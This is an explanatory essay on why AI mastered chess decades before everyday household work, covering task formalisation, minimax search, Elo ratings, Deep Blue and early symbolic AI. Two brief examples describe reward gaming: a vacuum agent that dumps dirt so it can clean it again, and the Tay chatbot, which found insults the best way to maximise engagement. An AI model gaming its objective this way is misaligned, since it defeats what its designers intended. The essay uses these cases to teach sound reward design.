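# Why machines mastered chess before everyday competence, and how the gap has been measured

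## What separates a chess board from the open world

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Machines took much longer to learn ordinary household work, which most adults do without thinking of it as a skill. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that could put dishes in a sink and make beds in homes that were absent from its training data. The researchers believed it was the first system to do such long jobs in new homes after learning the whole chain from camera images to arm movements. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Machines also became useful for city driving and office work decades after they became good at chess, and their performance there remains patchy.

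Most explanations of the gap start from the difference between bounded tasks and open worlds. The rules of a bounded task fix in advance every possible situation, every permitted action and the goal. Chess is the standard example. Kitchens, streets and offices are open worlds, where nobody can list beforehand all the relevant facts, the possible events or even the goal.

A setting can be nearly bounded even if it is physical, or open even if it exists only inside a computer. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives an example of each. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but the lighting never changes, only familiar parts appear, and the robot has two actions, accept and reject. A program that selects news stories for readers and sells advertising beside them works entirely on the internet, but it must handle human language, differing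 tastes and news sources that suddenly go offline.

### Two tasks side by side

Suppose one agent (a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal) has to choose a move in the middle of a chess game, and another has to tidy a stranger's kitchen after a meal.

| Property | Choosing a chess move | Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything relevant visible? | Yes. The board and a short record of earlier moves contain all that matters. | No. Cupboards are shut, and a photograph does not show whether the leftovers are still good. |
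| Are the rules known? | Yes, completely. | In part. General physics is familiar; this drawer's sticky runner and this family's habits are not. |
| Do actions have certain results? | Yes. Only the opponent's reply is uncertain, and it comes from a known list. | No. A wet glass may slip. |
| Are the options countable? | Yes, usually about 30. | No. A hand can reach a cup along endlessly many paths. |
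| Does the situation wait? | Yes, apart from the clock. | Not reliably. Pans boil over and people walk in. |
| Is the goal stated? | Yes: checkmate. | Loosely. "Tidy" varies from one household to the next. |
| Is success easy to check? | Yes for a finished game, much less so for a single move. | Someone has to look, and two people may disagree. |
| Can one restart for free? | Yes. A computer resets the board at once. | No. Somebody has to put the dishes back, and a broken plate stays broken. |
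| Do future cases resemble past ones? | Positions are often new, but the pieces and rules stay the same. | Objects, handles and layouts all change from home to home. |

*Environment types*, a teaching table from the National University of Singapore, compares chess with taxi driving. It classes chess with a clock as only partly static, because the position stays the same while the player thinks but the player's remaining time shrinks. In the table, both chess and driving require the agent to deal with other agents, and in both, earlier choices affect later ones. Because chess and driving share these features, neither feature can by itself explain why machines mastered chess first.

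Seeing everything is also different from knowing the rules. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see every card, while someone starting a new video game may see the whole map without knowing what the buttons do (both examples are from Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of the textbook). In the kitchen, a machine has neither a full view nor full knowledge of the rules.

Being able to restart a game at will lets a program practice. A simulator is a program that reproduces a task exactly or nearly so, and a chess simulator is exact because a program that applies the rules correctly reproduces the whole game. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, later a member of the *π0.5* team, explained that simulations could teach a robot arm some basic physics but missed the details of touching surfaces, so even screwing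 on a bottle cap required practice with real objects.

The last row of the table concerns distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. In *ROSA* (2025), a baseline robot model put an unfamiliar cube on a plate in half its attempts, but succeeded in only a fifth when the container was unfamiliar too. The paper's proposed method reached 80% on the harder version, so the size of the drop depends on the training. More recently, in *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence, the company behind *π0.5*, reports "first signs" of a robot recombining old skills to use kitchen appliances that are new to it, though this is the company's account of its own product.

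### Writing a task down

AI researchers commonly describe a task with four items:

- a set of states *S*, where a state contains everything about the situation that affects what can happen next;
- for each state *s*, a set of available actions *A(s)*;
- a rule *T* for what follows what, so that *T(s, a)* is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s* (or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next state);
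- a reward *R*, a number for how good an outcome is, or simply a test of whether the agent has reached the goal.

In chess, the state, the actions, their results and the reward can all be specified exactly. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) defines a state by five facts: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects whether castling is legal), what the last move was (which affects whether a pawn can capture en passant), and how many moves have passed since a pawn moved or a piece was captured (which determines one kind of draw). For simplicity, Shannon ignored the draw by repetition, which a list of earlier positions would cover. The actions are the legal moves, and each leads to exactly one new position. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, according to Quanta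 Magazine.

An exact description of this kind has mathematical consequences. Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a definite value *V*, whether or not anyone can compute it. Counting from White's side:

- if the game is over, *V(s) = R(s)*;
- if White is to move, *V(s)* is the largest value of *V(T(s, a))* over all legal moves *a*;
- if Black is to move, *V(s)* is the smallest such value.

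These three lines work backwards from finished games to sort every position into a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. The method is a form of search, which means working out the consequences of possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

Even chess is bounded only as an abstract game. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), covers the board, the moves, the aim and the ways a game can end in five short articles of its Laws of Chess. Many more pages deal with displaced pieces, faulty clocks and players who press the clock without having moved. FIDE acknowledges in the preface that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations" and relies on the arbiter's judgement. A chess program avoids nearly all of these problems because it plays only the abstract game, while people handle the practical side of the tournament.

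In the kitchen, each of the four items requires a decision by the designer. Black and colleagues could not give their robot the full state of the room, so they gave it images from its cameras, the positions of its joints, grippers and torso, and the speed of its base. This description left out anything inside a closed cupboard and any spill hidden behind the robot's own arm. For actions, they chose 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot, updated 50 times a second. These numbers set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the wheels. They could instead have chosen motor forces or whole subtasks described in words, and the model does produce a phrase such as "pick up the plate" before the numbers.

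A chess program is given rules that determine exactly what position follows each move. The robot model had no such rules to plan with, because it learned by imitating demonstrations and its controller has no separate trajectory planning or collision detection. *World Action Planner* (2026) adds a learned model that estimates what a robot's candidate actions would lead to. On real-robot tasks that were new to the system, planning with these predictions succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for a version that reasoned about the task but did not predict the results of its actions. The comparison covers only two such tasks with 20 trials each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the large difference suggests that even imperfect predictions help.

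The last difference is the goal. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses "clean the kitchen" as its example of a vague command that a robot system has to break into concrete subtasks. Black and colleagues replaced it with score sheets. In the dishes task, four items stand near a sink, and the robot earns one point for each item it picks up and another for each it places in the sink, to a maximum of eight. This is a sensible way to compare robots, but a robot that lifts every dish and puts none in the sink gets half marks, and one that chips a bowl loses no points.

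Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the general point decades earlier in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed six conditions for a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution and a description of the effects of actions that matches the laws of nature "with complete accuracy". He concluded that such problems hardly ever occur naturally, and that people create them by formalizing messier ones. He contrasted them with an architect's task of designing a house. No list of materials and shapes is complete, no test settles which design is right, and the finished building differs from the plans, with doors that stick, foundations that settle and roofs that leak. Chess is unusual because people invented it and its rules define it, so a correct statement of the rules cannot turn out to be false in the way that a description of a real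 kitchen always can.

### Size is a different matter

It is tempting to think that the open world is hard simply because it contains so many possibilities. Chess shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Shannon took from a study of master games the figure of about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by White and one by Black then give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, or roughly 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so the number of possible continuations from the starting position is about

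(10^3)^40 = 10^120.

He considered the estimate conservative because players usually resign well before checkmate. He wrote that a machine examining one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though on his assumptions the true figure is nearer 10^106. A dictionary with the right move for every position would be no more practical, since he estimated that there were roughly 10^43 positions. But he thought it "trivial" to write a program that merely plays legal chess, because the rules are so short.

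A task can be badly stated no matter how few states it has. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, each clean or dirty, which has eight states once the vacuum's position is counted. If the designer rewards the vacuum for the amount of dirt it cleans up, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. They recommend rewarding a clean floor instead.

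Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he expected existing AI techniques to extend to the ill-structured kind. In his view, a problem's structure depends partly on the power of whoever is solving it. The best move in chess is well defined in principle, but no real player can compute it, so a program works with an approximate score and has to revise its picture of the game as unexpected replies arrive. He therefore called chess ill structured over the course of a whole game. This is a fair description of playing chess, and it explains why machines took decades to master it. This difficulty shrinks as computers get faster, even though the rules stay the same, but faster computing alone does not reveal what is in a closed cupboard or what the owner means by tidy.

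### Three meanings of "hard"

Much confusion about the gap comes from using "hard" in three senses. A task is hard for people if few can do it well or if doing it well takes long training. It is hard for machines if the methods and hardware of a given date cannot do it reliably, so the answer changes over time. It is hard to specify if nobody can write down the states, actions, rules and goal in a way that guarantees a high score means people got what they wanted.

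A task can be hard for people, hard for machines or hard to specify, in almost any combination. Playing chess well is hard for people but easy to specify, and it was hard for machines until the 1990s. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has a short arithmetical rule for perfect play, and Shannon could already point to a machine that played it perfectly. Screwing on a bottle cap is easy for people and fairly easy to specify (the cap is on and does not leak), but it was hard for the robot arms that Finn described. For the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016, the task was easier to perform than to specify. Tay met its objective of engaging people, but the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults had turned out to be the best way to do so, and Tay was offline again in less than a day. Tidying a strange kitchen is easy for people but hard for machines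 and hard to specify.

Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa, concerns only the first two meanings. The third helps explain why research began with chess. Shannon gave several reasons for this choice, including that the problem is "sharply defined" in its moves and its goal. People also generally thought skilful play required thinking, so a successful program would force them either to accept mechanized thought or to narrow their idea of thinking. He hoped the solution would help with other problems, including translation and military decisions. But because chess is hard for people and easy to specify, success at it is weak evidence about tasks that are easy for people and hard to specify.

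### Why the gap has no natural unit

Chess has an excellent measure of skill in the Elo rating, a number computed from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores against each other. The system works because everyone plays the same game, and FIDE rates only games that follow its Laws. Kitchen work has no comparable measure. Black and colleagues report a percentage of the points on their scoring sheets, but a different sheet, home or set of dishes would give a different percentage, and there is no way to convert a difference in Elo rating into an amount of kitchen work.

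Chess and robot trials also count failures differently. A chess player who runs out of time normally loses the game, and the loss counts towards the rating. Black and colleagues cancelled some trials because of robot failures or lack of time, and left those trials out of their results. That was reasonable for their purpose of comparing two versions of a model in the same rooms, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to how often a household would end up with a tidy kitchen. Robot trials are also slow. Black and colleagues' standard comparison used 40 runs per model, many lasting several minutes, whereas a chess program can play thousands of games overnight.

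Chess skill and everyday competence have no shared unit of measurement, but machines can be compared with people in each domain. However, the comparison is usually with a champion who has trained for a lifetime in chess, and with almost any adult in the kitchen, so "human level" means very different amounts of skill. Tasks in both domains could also be measured by how much money they are worth or how long a person needs to do them, but each measure depends on assumptions about which people, which tasks and what standard of work to use.

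Published scores also tend to come disproportionately from the kind of task machines do best, because tests are easiest to run and repeat when a task is already close to bounded. To score a machine on kitchen work, researchers have to fix the rooms, the objects and the scoring rules beforehand, and each of these decisions removes some of the openness they set out to study.

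## How search mastered chess, 1950–1997

People built chess machines before they had computers. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo made a device that played king and rook against a lone king and always forced checkmate. Shannon pointed out that this ending is fairly simple because explicit rules can be written for playing it. Nobody could write such rules for a whole game, so a program would need something closer to judgement to play one well.

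Shannon hoped that the solution would carry over to other problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote the chess program NSS in the late 1950s, went further and argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. In 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

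In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study Drosophila, a fruit fly, because it breeds quickly and cheaply and because much of what they learn from it applies to other animals. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, adopted the comparison, and his *AI as Sport* (1997) credits Kronrod with it. Chess could play this role only if researchers could also learn something about other problems from the methods that worked in chess.

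### Looking a few moves ahead

In principle, a program could find the value of every position by working backwards from finished games, but chess has far too many continuations. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating who stood better. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. In his example, the program counts each feature below for White, subtracts Black's count, multiplies the difference by a weight and adds up the results.

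| Feature counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal moves available | 0.1 |

Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has an extra pawn, and White has one more isolated pawn and five more legal moves than Black. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so White is about two pawns ahead. The king is worth 200, so losing it outweighs everything else.

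Shannon admitted that the last two weights were rough guesses and that such principles hold only on average. Still, a single number can be a good guide to a distant result. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan ran Stockfish, a modern chess program, on games between players of similar strength and compared its score for each position with the points the players went on to win. The results lay almost exactly on a smooth S-shaped curve. Stockfish's scores come from looking ahead as well as from a formula, so this does not confirm Shannon's own weights, but it helps explain why a program can stop searching well before checkmate and still choose sensible moves.

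The program chooses a move by the minimax rule, which assumes that White will pick the highest score available and Black the lowest. Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. In the table, the lowest score in each row comes from his tree, and the other scores are invented examples.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | What White can count on |
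|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

White should play A. A program that follows minimax to the letter evaluates nine positions to find this out. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +1.
2. It turns to B, where the first reply scores −7. Black can do at least this well against B, so B cannot be better than A, whatever the other replies lead to. The program skips them.
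3. It turns to C, where the first reply scores +3 and settles nothing. The second scores −6, so C cannot be better than A either, and the program skips the third.

The program has now evaluated six positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree it tracks two bounds. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a branch as soon as the two meet. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the method was invented by Newell and Simon, and also by McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno, who each found it independently.

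How many evaluations the program can skip depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it had looked at B, then C, then A, it could have skipped none. If it had started with A and then looked at the strongest reply to each of the other moves first, it would have needed only five evaluations.

### How much pruning saves

A half-move, or ply, is one move by one player. If each player has 35 legal moves at every turn, then looking eight half-moves ahead leads to

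35^8 ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 positions.

With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only

35^4 + 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 positions.

The exponent halves because the program has to consider every reply to a good move but needs only one strong reply to reject a bad one. The tree therefore branches fully only at every second level. At a million positions a second, searching the full tree would take 26 days, and searching the pruned tree would take three seconds. With good move ordering, a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

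Programmers found good substitutes for perfect ordering, which is impossible because a program that could already pick the best move would not need to search. In iterative deepening, the program searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and starts each round with the moves that looked best in the last. It also tries "killer" moves early, which are replies that have just refuted a similar move, and it stores positions it has already scored in case another sequence of moves leads to them. Regan estimates that with good cutoffs, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six instead of 35. Later programs brought the factor below two by searching unpromising moves less deeply, though this occasionally made them miss something.

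The program also needs a rule for where to stop searching. If it stops just after White has captured a queen, it counts White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to capture White's queen in return. Shannon proposed evaluating only "quiescent" positions, in which no captures or checks are pending, and following forcing sequences until they reach one.

Shannon also expected a good program to be selective. He estimated, before alpha-beta pruning existed, that examining every sequence of three moves by each side would require about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at an optimistic one microsecond each. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered just 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing. He therefore preferred a program that followed checks, captures and threats and ignored pointless moves.

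Many early programs did select this way, but they sometimes threw out good moves. According to McCarthy, programmers stopped discarding moves in advance around 1969 and relied on computing power to examine them all. Their programs played better as a result.

### What one more half-move was worth

Programmers needed to measure the benefit of deeper search, and chess players already had a scale in the Elo rating, which FIDE adopted at the start of the 1970s. If one player is rated *x* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

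p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so *p* = 1/1.316, or 76%. Over ten games the stronger player should score about 7.6 points, counting a draw as half a point. After the games, each player's rating changes by a constant, *K*, times the difference between the actual and expected score. With *K* = 10, the stronger player would gain nine points for scoring 8.5 instead of 7.6.

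The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to everybody's rating would not change its predictions. A computer's rating can therefore be compared with human ratings only if the computer, or an opponent it has faced, has played rated humans.

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories with Joe Condon, measured the effect of search depth by having Belle play against itself, with one side allowed to look further ahead. He used the formula to convert the scores into rating differences. Regan reports that each extra half-move was worth about 200 points at single-digit depths. In a later experiment, Condon and Thompson found that the gains shrank beyond a depth of seven.

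Thompson's result, combined with the extra computing needed to search deeper, gives a rough estimate of how much a faster machine improves a program's play. If one more half-move takes six times the computing and adds 200 rating points, then doubling a machine's speed adds a little under 80. A team could gain those points by buying or building a faster machine, without understanding chess any better.

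By 1990 researchers disagreed about how much deeper search would improve chess programs. Hans Berliner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who had run their own self-play experiments, warned that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, who had built the machine Deep Thought at the same university, projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 half-moves deep, and beyond 30 in some lines, would reach a rating of 3400.

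Faster hardware was only part of the reason chess programs improved. In a 2014 experiment that Regan cites, a new program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. The newer program won because of better software, including the methods for cutting down the search. Programmers had learned a good deal about searching a tree of moves, but much less about how people play well while examining so few positions.

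### Four decades of computer ratings

Mac Hack, a program from MIT, played in amateur tournaments in 1967 and reached a US rating of roughly 1400, the level of a casual club player. In 1968 David Levy, an international master rated 2380 by FIDE, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet by defeating Chess 4.7 in 1978. In the early 1980s Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first provisional ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a master. Berliner's Hitech passed 2400 in 1988. Deep Thought then reached a rating of 2552 and became the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in regulation play.

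These ratings are based on few games. All the notable matches between people and computers under tournament conditions over about forty years total only a few hundred games, and the US federation treats any rating from 25 games or fewer as provisional. Regan tried to get more information from the games by rating the moves instead of the results. He used a strong program, Rybka 3, to evaluate each move, then converted the size and frequency of the errors into a rating, calibrated on thousands of games by people of known strength.

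| Year | Program | Event | Regan's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Match with Levy | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | US Open | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | Hitech | Open tournaments | 2495 ± 270 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Match with Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Match with Vladimir Kramnik | 2985 ± 160 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, on a phone | Mercosur tournament | 2905 ± 165 |

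The margins are too wide for any single step in the table to mean much, and the method loses precision above about 3000 because it measures agreement with Rybka. But the overall rise is clear, and it is consistent with the ratings people gave the early machines at the time.

After 2006 the best programs had little reason to play people, and their ratings came mainly from games against one another. In 2017 the leading engine competition listed no program above 3230. The highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. At face value, the gap of about 350 points means that a program rated 3230 would score 88% against Carlsen at his peak, but hardly any games connect the two scales, so this is an extrapolation. Regan also suspects that chess ratings have a ceiling. If today's engines can draw some fixed share of games even against a perfect opponent, the rating formula limits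 how far above them that opponent's rating can be.

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec had tried a quicker measure in the late 1970s. Their test was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It had 24 positions, half about tactics and half about strategy, mainly the handling of pawns. People of different strengths solved between two and 21 of them, roughly in line with their ratings, and Belle's answers suggested a rating of 2150. Modern programs solve the tactical half instantly. Stockfish 8, running on an eight-year-old PC, needed no more than 20 seconds to find the key move in the position Bratko and Kopec considered hardest. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every strong program gets nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. Elo ratings have lasted longer because the test becomes harder whenever the opponents improve.

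### Deep Blue

Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second. Part of its team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990 and began work on the machine that became Deep Blue. The 1997 version linked 30 computers, each with 16 chips designed only for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together, the 480 chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged about 200 million, partly because it is hard to divide a search tree among processors without wasting work.

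Hsu considered speed secondary. The team spent much of its effort on the evaluation function, which covered roughly 8,000 features of a position, including pawn structure, king safety and control of open lines. It tried to include every evaluation term it could find in chess books, and terms for computers' known weaknesses. For the opening, the machine had about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had helped to prepare, and statistics from some 700,000 master games. For the endgame, it could look up the correct result of any position with five pieces or fewer and of some with six.

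Hsu had earlier been wary of this much expert advice. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records a 1991 conference panel at which he reported that several rounds of changes by strong players had failed to improve Deep Thought's evaluation and had sometimes made it worse. He suggested that experts should name the features that matter and that statistics from game collections should set most of the weights. Deep Blue still depended on people to correct it, and Hsu reports that the team changed weights between games of the 1997 match. Shannon had foreseen this weakness in a machine that could not learn from its mistakes. Programs such as AlphaZero later learned their evaluation by playing against themselves.

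Garry Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996. In the rematch in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. Deep Blue won the last game and took the match 3½ to 2½. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating 58 points above the opponent's. If Kasparov had won the last game, the same formula would have put Deep Blue 58 points below him.

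Regan's estimates add to the doubt about how much the machine had improved. He rated Deep Blue's moves at about 2915 in the match it lost and 2850 in the match it won, a difference well within the margins of error. He rated Kasparov's moves at about 2600 both times, although Kasparov's official rating peaked at 2851. The rematch showed that a machine could beat the champion under tournament conditions, but six games were too few to show that it was the stronger player. Later results removed that doubt. Kasparov wrote that real competition between people and machines ended soon after the rematch and that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

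Deep Blue was nearly 300 times as fast as Deep Thought. At 200 points for every sixfold increase in speed, this should have added about 630 points and produced a rating near 3200, even without the better evaluation function. Regan's estimate of 2850 is well below that, so the returns to depth had diminished, as Berliner's group expected in 1990. But the group was wrong to think the championship was out of reach, and the knowledge Deep Blue gained in the meantime was mostly the kind that fits into a weighted sum.

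Other forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Simon had predicted ten years, but it took forty. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist on the 1991 panel, expected conventional methods to fall short of the champion "for a long time to come" and said that even a machine a thousand times faster would be unable to handle some positions. Six years later a smaller increase in speed was enough to win the match, though computers still could not handle some positions. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Tony Marsland, also on the panel, came closest, expecting the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five.

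### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy was unimpressed by how the machines had won. After Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster, McCarthy (1989) complained that it did millions of times as much computation as its opponent and that chess programming had become a sport and a business. In his 1997 review he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if scientists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

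McCarthy complained that programmers had dropped or never mastered certain methods that people use. People discard most moves without examining them. They also reason by analogy, so they don't try a move that failed in a similar position unless something relevant has changed, whereas programs reject the same bad move millions of times. And people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while a program that treated the board as a whole would face too many moves to look far ahead.

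He thought that Go, which offers up to 361 moves in a position, would force programmers to return to these methods. He was partly right, because successful Go programs do have to select moves. But he also called partitioning the board "absolutely necessary" for Go, and programs later beat the best players without any explicit procedure for it, by combining search with learned judgement.

The 1991 panel had already argued over the same question. Schaeffer said that most work on chess programs had become engineering, because making a program 10% faster brought a quick reward, while building one that learned might take years. Researchers still could not explain how search and knowledge interacted or the errors each introduced. David Wilkins, also on the panel, added that chess lets researchers ignore noise, failed actions and new kinds of events, all of which matter in real settings. He favoured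 a tournament in which programs would get the rules of a new game only at the start of the match, so that nobody could tune an evaluation function beforehand. That would have tested more than skill at chess, though each game would still have come with complete rules.

Marsland defended competition, arguing that twenty years of computer championships had shown which methods worked and how much programs improved each year. He wanted comparable contests for theorem proving and machine translation. McCarthy also wanted to keep tournaments, but he proposed strict limits on computing power so that programs would have to win through better ideas.

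Chess research also produced results that others could use. Schaeffer, despite his criticism, listed iterative deepening among the ideas that apply to other search problems, and he counted the power of simple search as a discovery. Many researchers had assumed that skilful play required human-like thought. Deep Blue's victory was strong evidence that, at least in chess, a machine could replace much of that thought by examining enough positions.

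Search also corrected what experts believed about chess. Experts had long taught that a player defending with a king and rook against a king and queen must keep the rook close to the king, or the queen would attack both at once and win the rook. Thompson computed every position of this ending and found that the defender could often move the rook away from the king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle's perfect defence within the 50 moves the rules allowed. Browne failed at his first attempt, studied the ending at length, and captured the rook on move 50 of his second.

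By 2017 researchers had extended such tables to every ending with up to seven pieces. The tables fill 140 terabytes and include a forced win that takes 545 moves, which no person could have worked out. Researchers computed all of this from the short rules of chess, without observing anything outside the game.

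## Why programs built for small symbolic worlds failed outside them, 1966–1995

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed years of government-funded research on machine translation, one of the problems Shannon had hoped chess would help with, and judged it a failure. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, attributed the trouble to the computer's lack of knowledge about what the text described. His example was a sentence in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution." French has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", so a translator has to decide who "they" are. Grammar does not settle this, so the translator has to know that councilmen are more likely to fear violence than to advocate revolution.

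Chess programs don't need knowledge of the wider world, because the rules contain every fact that bears on the game. A translator knows too much for anyone to write down, but Terry Winograd at MIT wrote down everything about a small world made up of a table, a box and a few toy blocks.

### A table, a box and some blocks

Winograd's program, SHRDLU, carried on typed conversations about a scene on a computer screen, in which a simulated one-armed robot moved blocks and pyramids. At one point, while the robot was holding a large red block, the user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. The program handled the request in several steps:

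1. It worked out that "the one you are holding" meant the red block.
2. It compared the heights of the blocks and found a blue one that was taller.
3. It had to decide whether "it" meant the blue block or the red one. It chose the blue block and printed a message to tell the user so.
4. The hand could hold only one object, so the program found a free space and put the red block down. It then picked up the blue block and placed it in the box.
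5. It replied "OK."

The program also recorded its goals. When the user asked why it had moved a certain pyramid, and kept asking "why?" after each answer, it gave successively larger goals, ending with the user's original request.

This was far beyond anything earlier programs had done with language, but Winograd had made many decisions about the world in advance.

| Question | What Winograd settled | What this left out |
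|---|---|---|
| What is in the scene? | The program starts with the size, shape, colour and exact position of every object. | Having to look |
| How can objects lie? | Always square to the table, because nothing rotates. | A block that has tipped over |
| What holds an object up? | The one thing directly below its centre. | A bridge resting on two blocks |
| How does the hand grip? | It moves above the object and switches on a "magnet". | Weight, shape and slipping |
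| What can happen? | Only what the robot does: it moves its hand, grasps and lets go. | Someone bumping the table |

Winograd wanted a world that people could talk about in many ways, and he did not claim to have simulated a real robot. Some extensions would have been easy. A programmer could have added a mauve block just by stating that mauve was a colour and that the block was mauve. But adding a bridge would have required a new account of what it means for one thing to support another, and Winograd noted that a real robot would need such an account.

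### A plan in three steps

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were working with a real robot that moved about and pushed boxes. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a program that would plan the robot's actions. They pointed out that a simple table of values can usually represent a puzzle or a game, whereas a robot needs many facts about objects, open spaces and boundaries. STRIPS represented these facts as statements in logic. For each action, it listed the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements to delete afterwards and the statements to add.

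In their example, the robot is at place *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. The robot has two actions:

- **goto(x, y)** requires the robot to be at *x*. It deletes "the robot is at *x*" and adds "the robot is at *y*."
- **push(u, x, y)** requires the robot and object *u* to be at *x*. It deletes both of those statements and adds that the robot and *u* are at *y*.

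STRIPS compares the goal with the current facts and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. C has to leave *c*, so the robot must go to *c* and push it. The program does not yet choose where C will end up. It then considers B, which the robot can push only from *b*. The program can satisfy this condition by choosing *b* as the destination for C, because pushing C there also brings the robot there.

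| Action | Robot | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| goto(*a*, *c*) | *c* | *b* | *c* |
| push(C, *c*, *b*) | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| push(B, *b*, *k*) | *k* | *k* | *b* |

The plan is short, but it sends C to the place where B already is. The example includes a rule that one object cannot be in two places, but none against two objects being in one place. Whether the plan would work in a real room depends on how large a "place" is and whether C would bump into B on the way. The logic is sound, and any mistake would be in the programmer's description of the room.

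### The growth of combinations

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill spent two months surveying AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university research in the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the general-purpose work between them, which he called "building robots". He included chess programs and SHRDLU in this category. According to an overview published with the report, British academics and funding bodies lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

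Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the "combinatorial explosion", the steep rise in the number of ways to combine facts or actions as a program's store of knowledge grows. The number of continuations in chess rises in much the same way with each extra move. Lighthill noted that SHRDLU had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop. Winograd reported that the program took five to 20 seconds a sentence and had a vocabulary of about 200 words. Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

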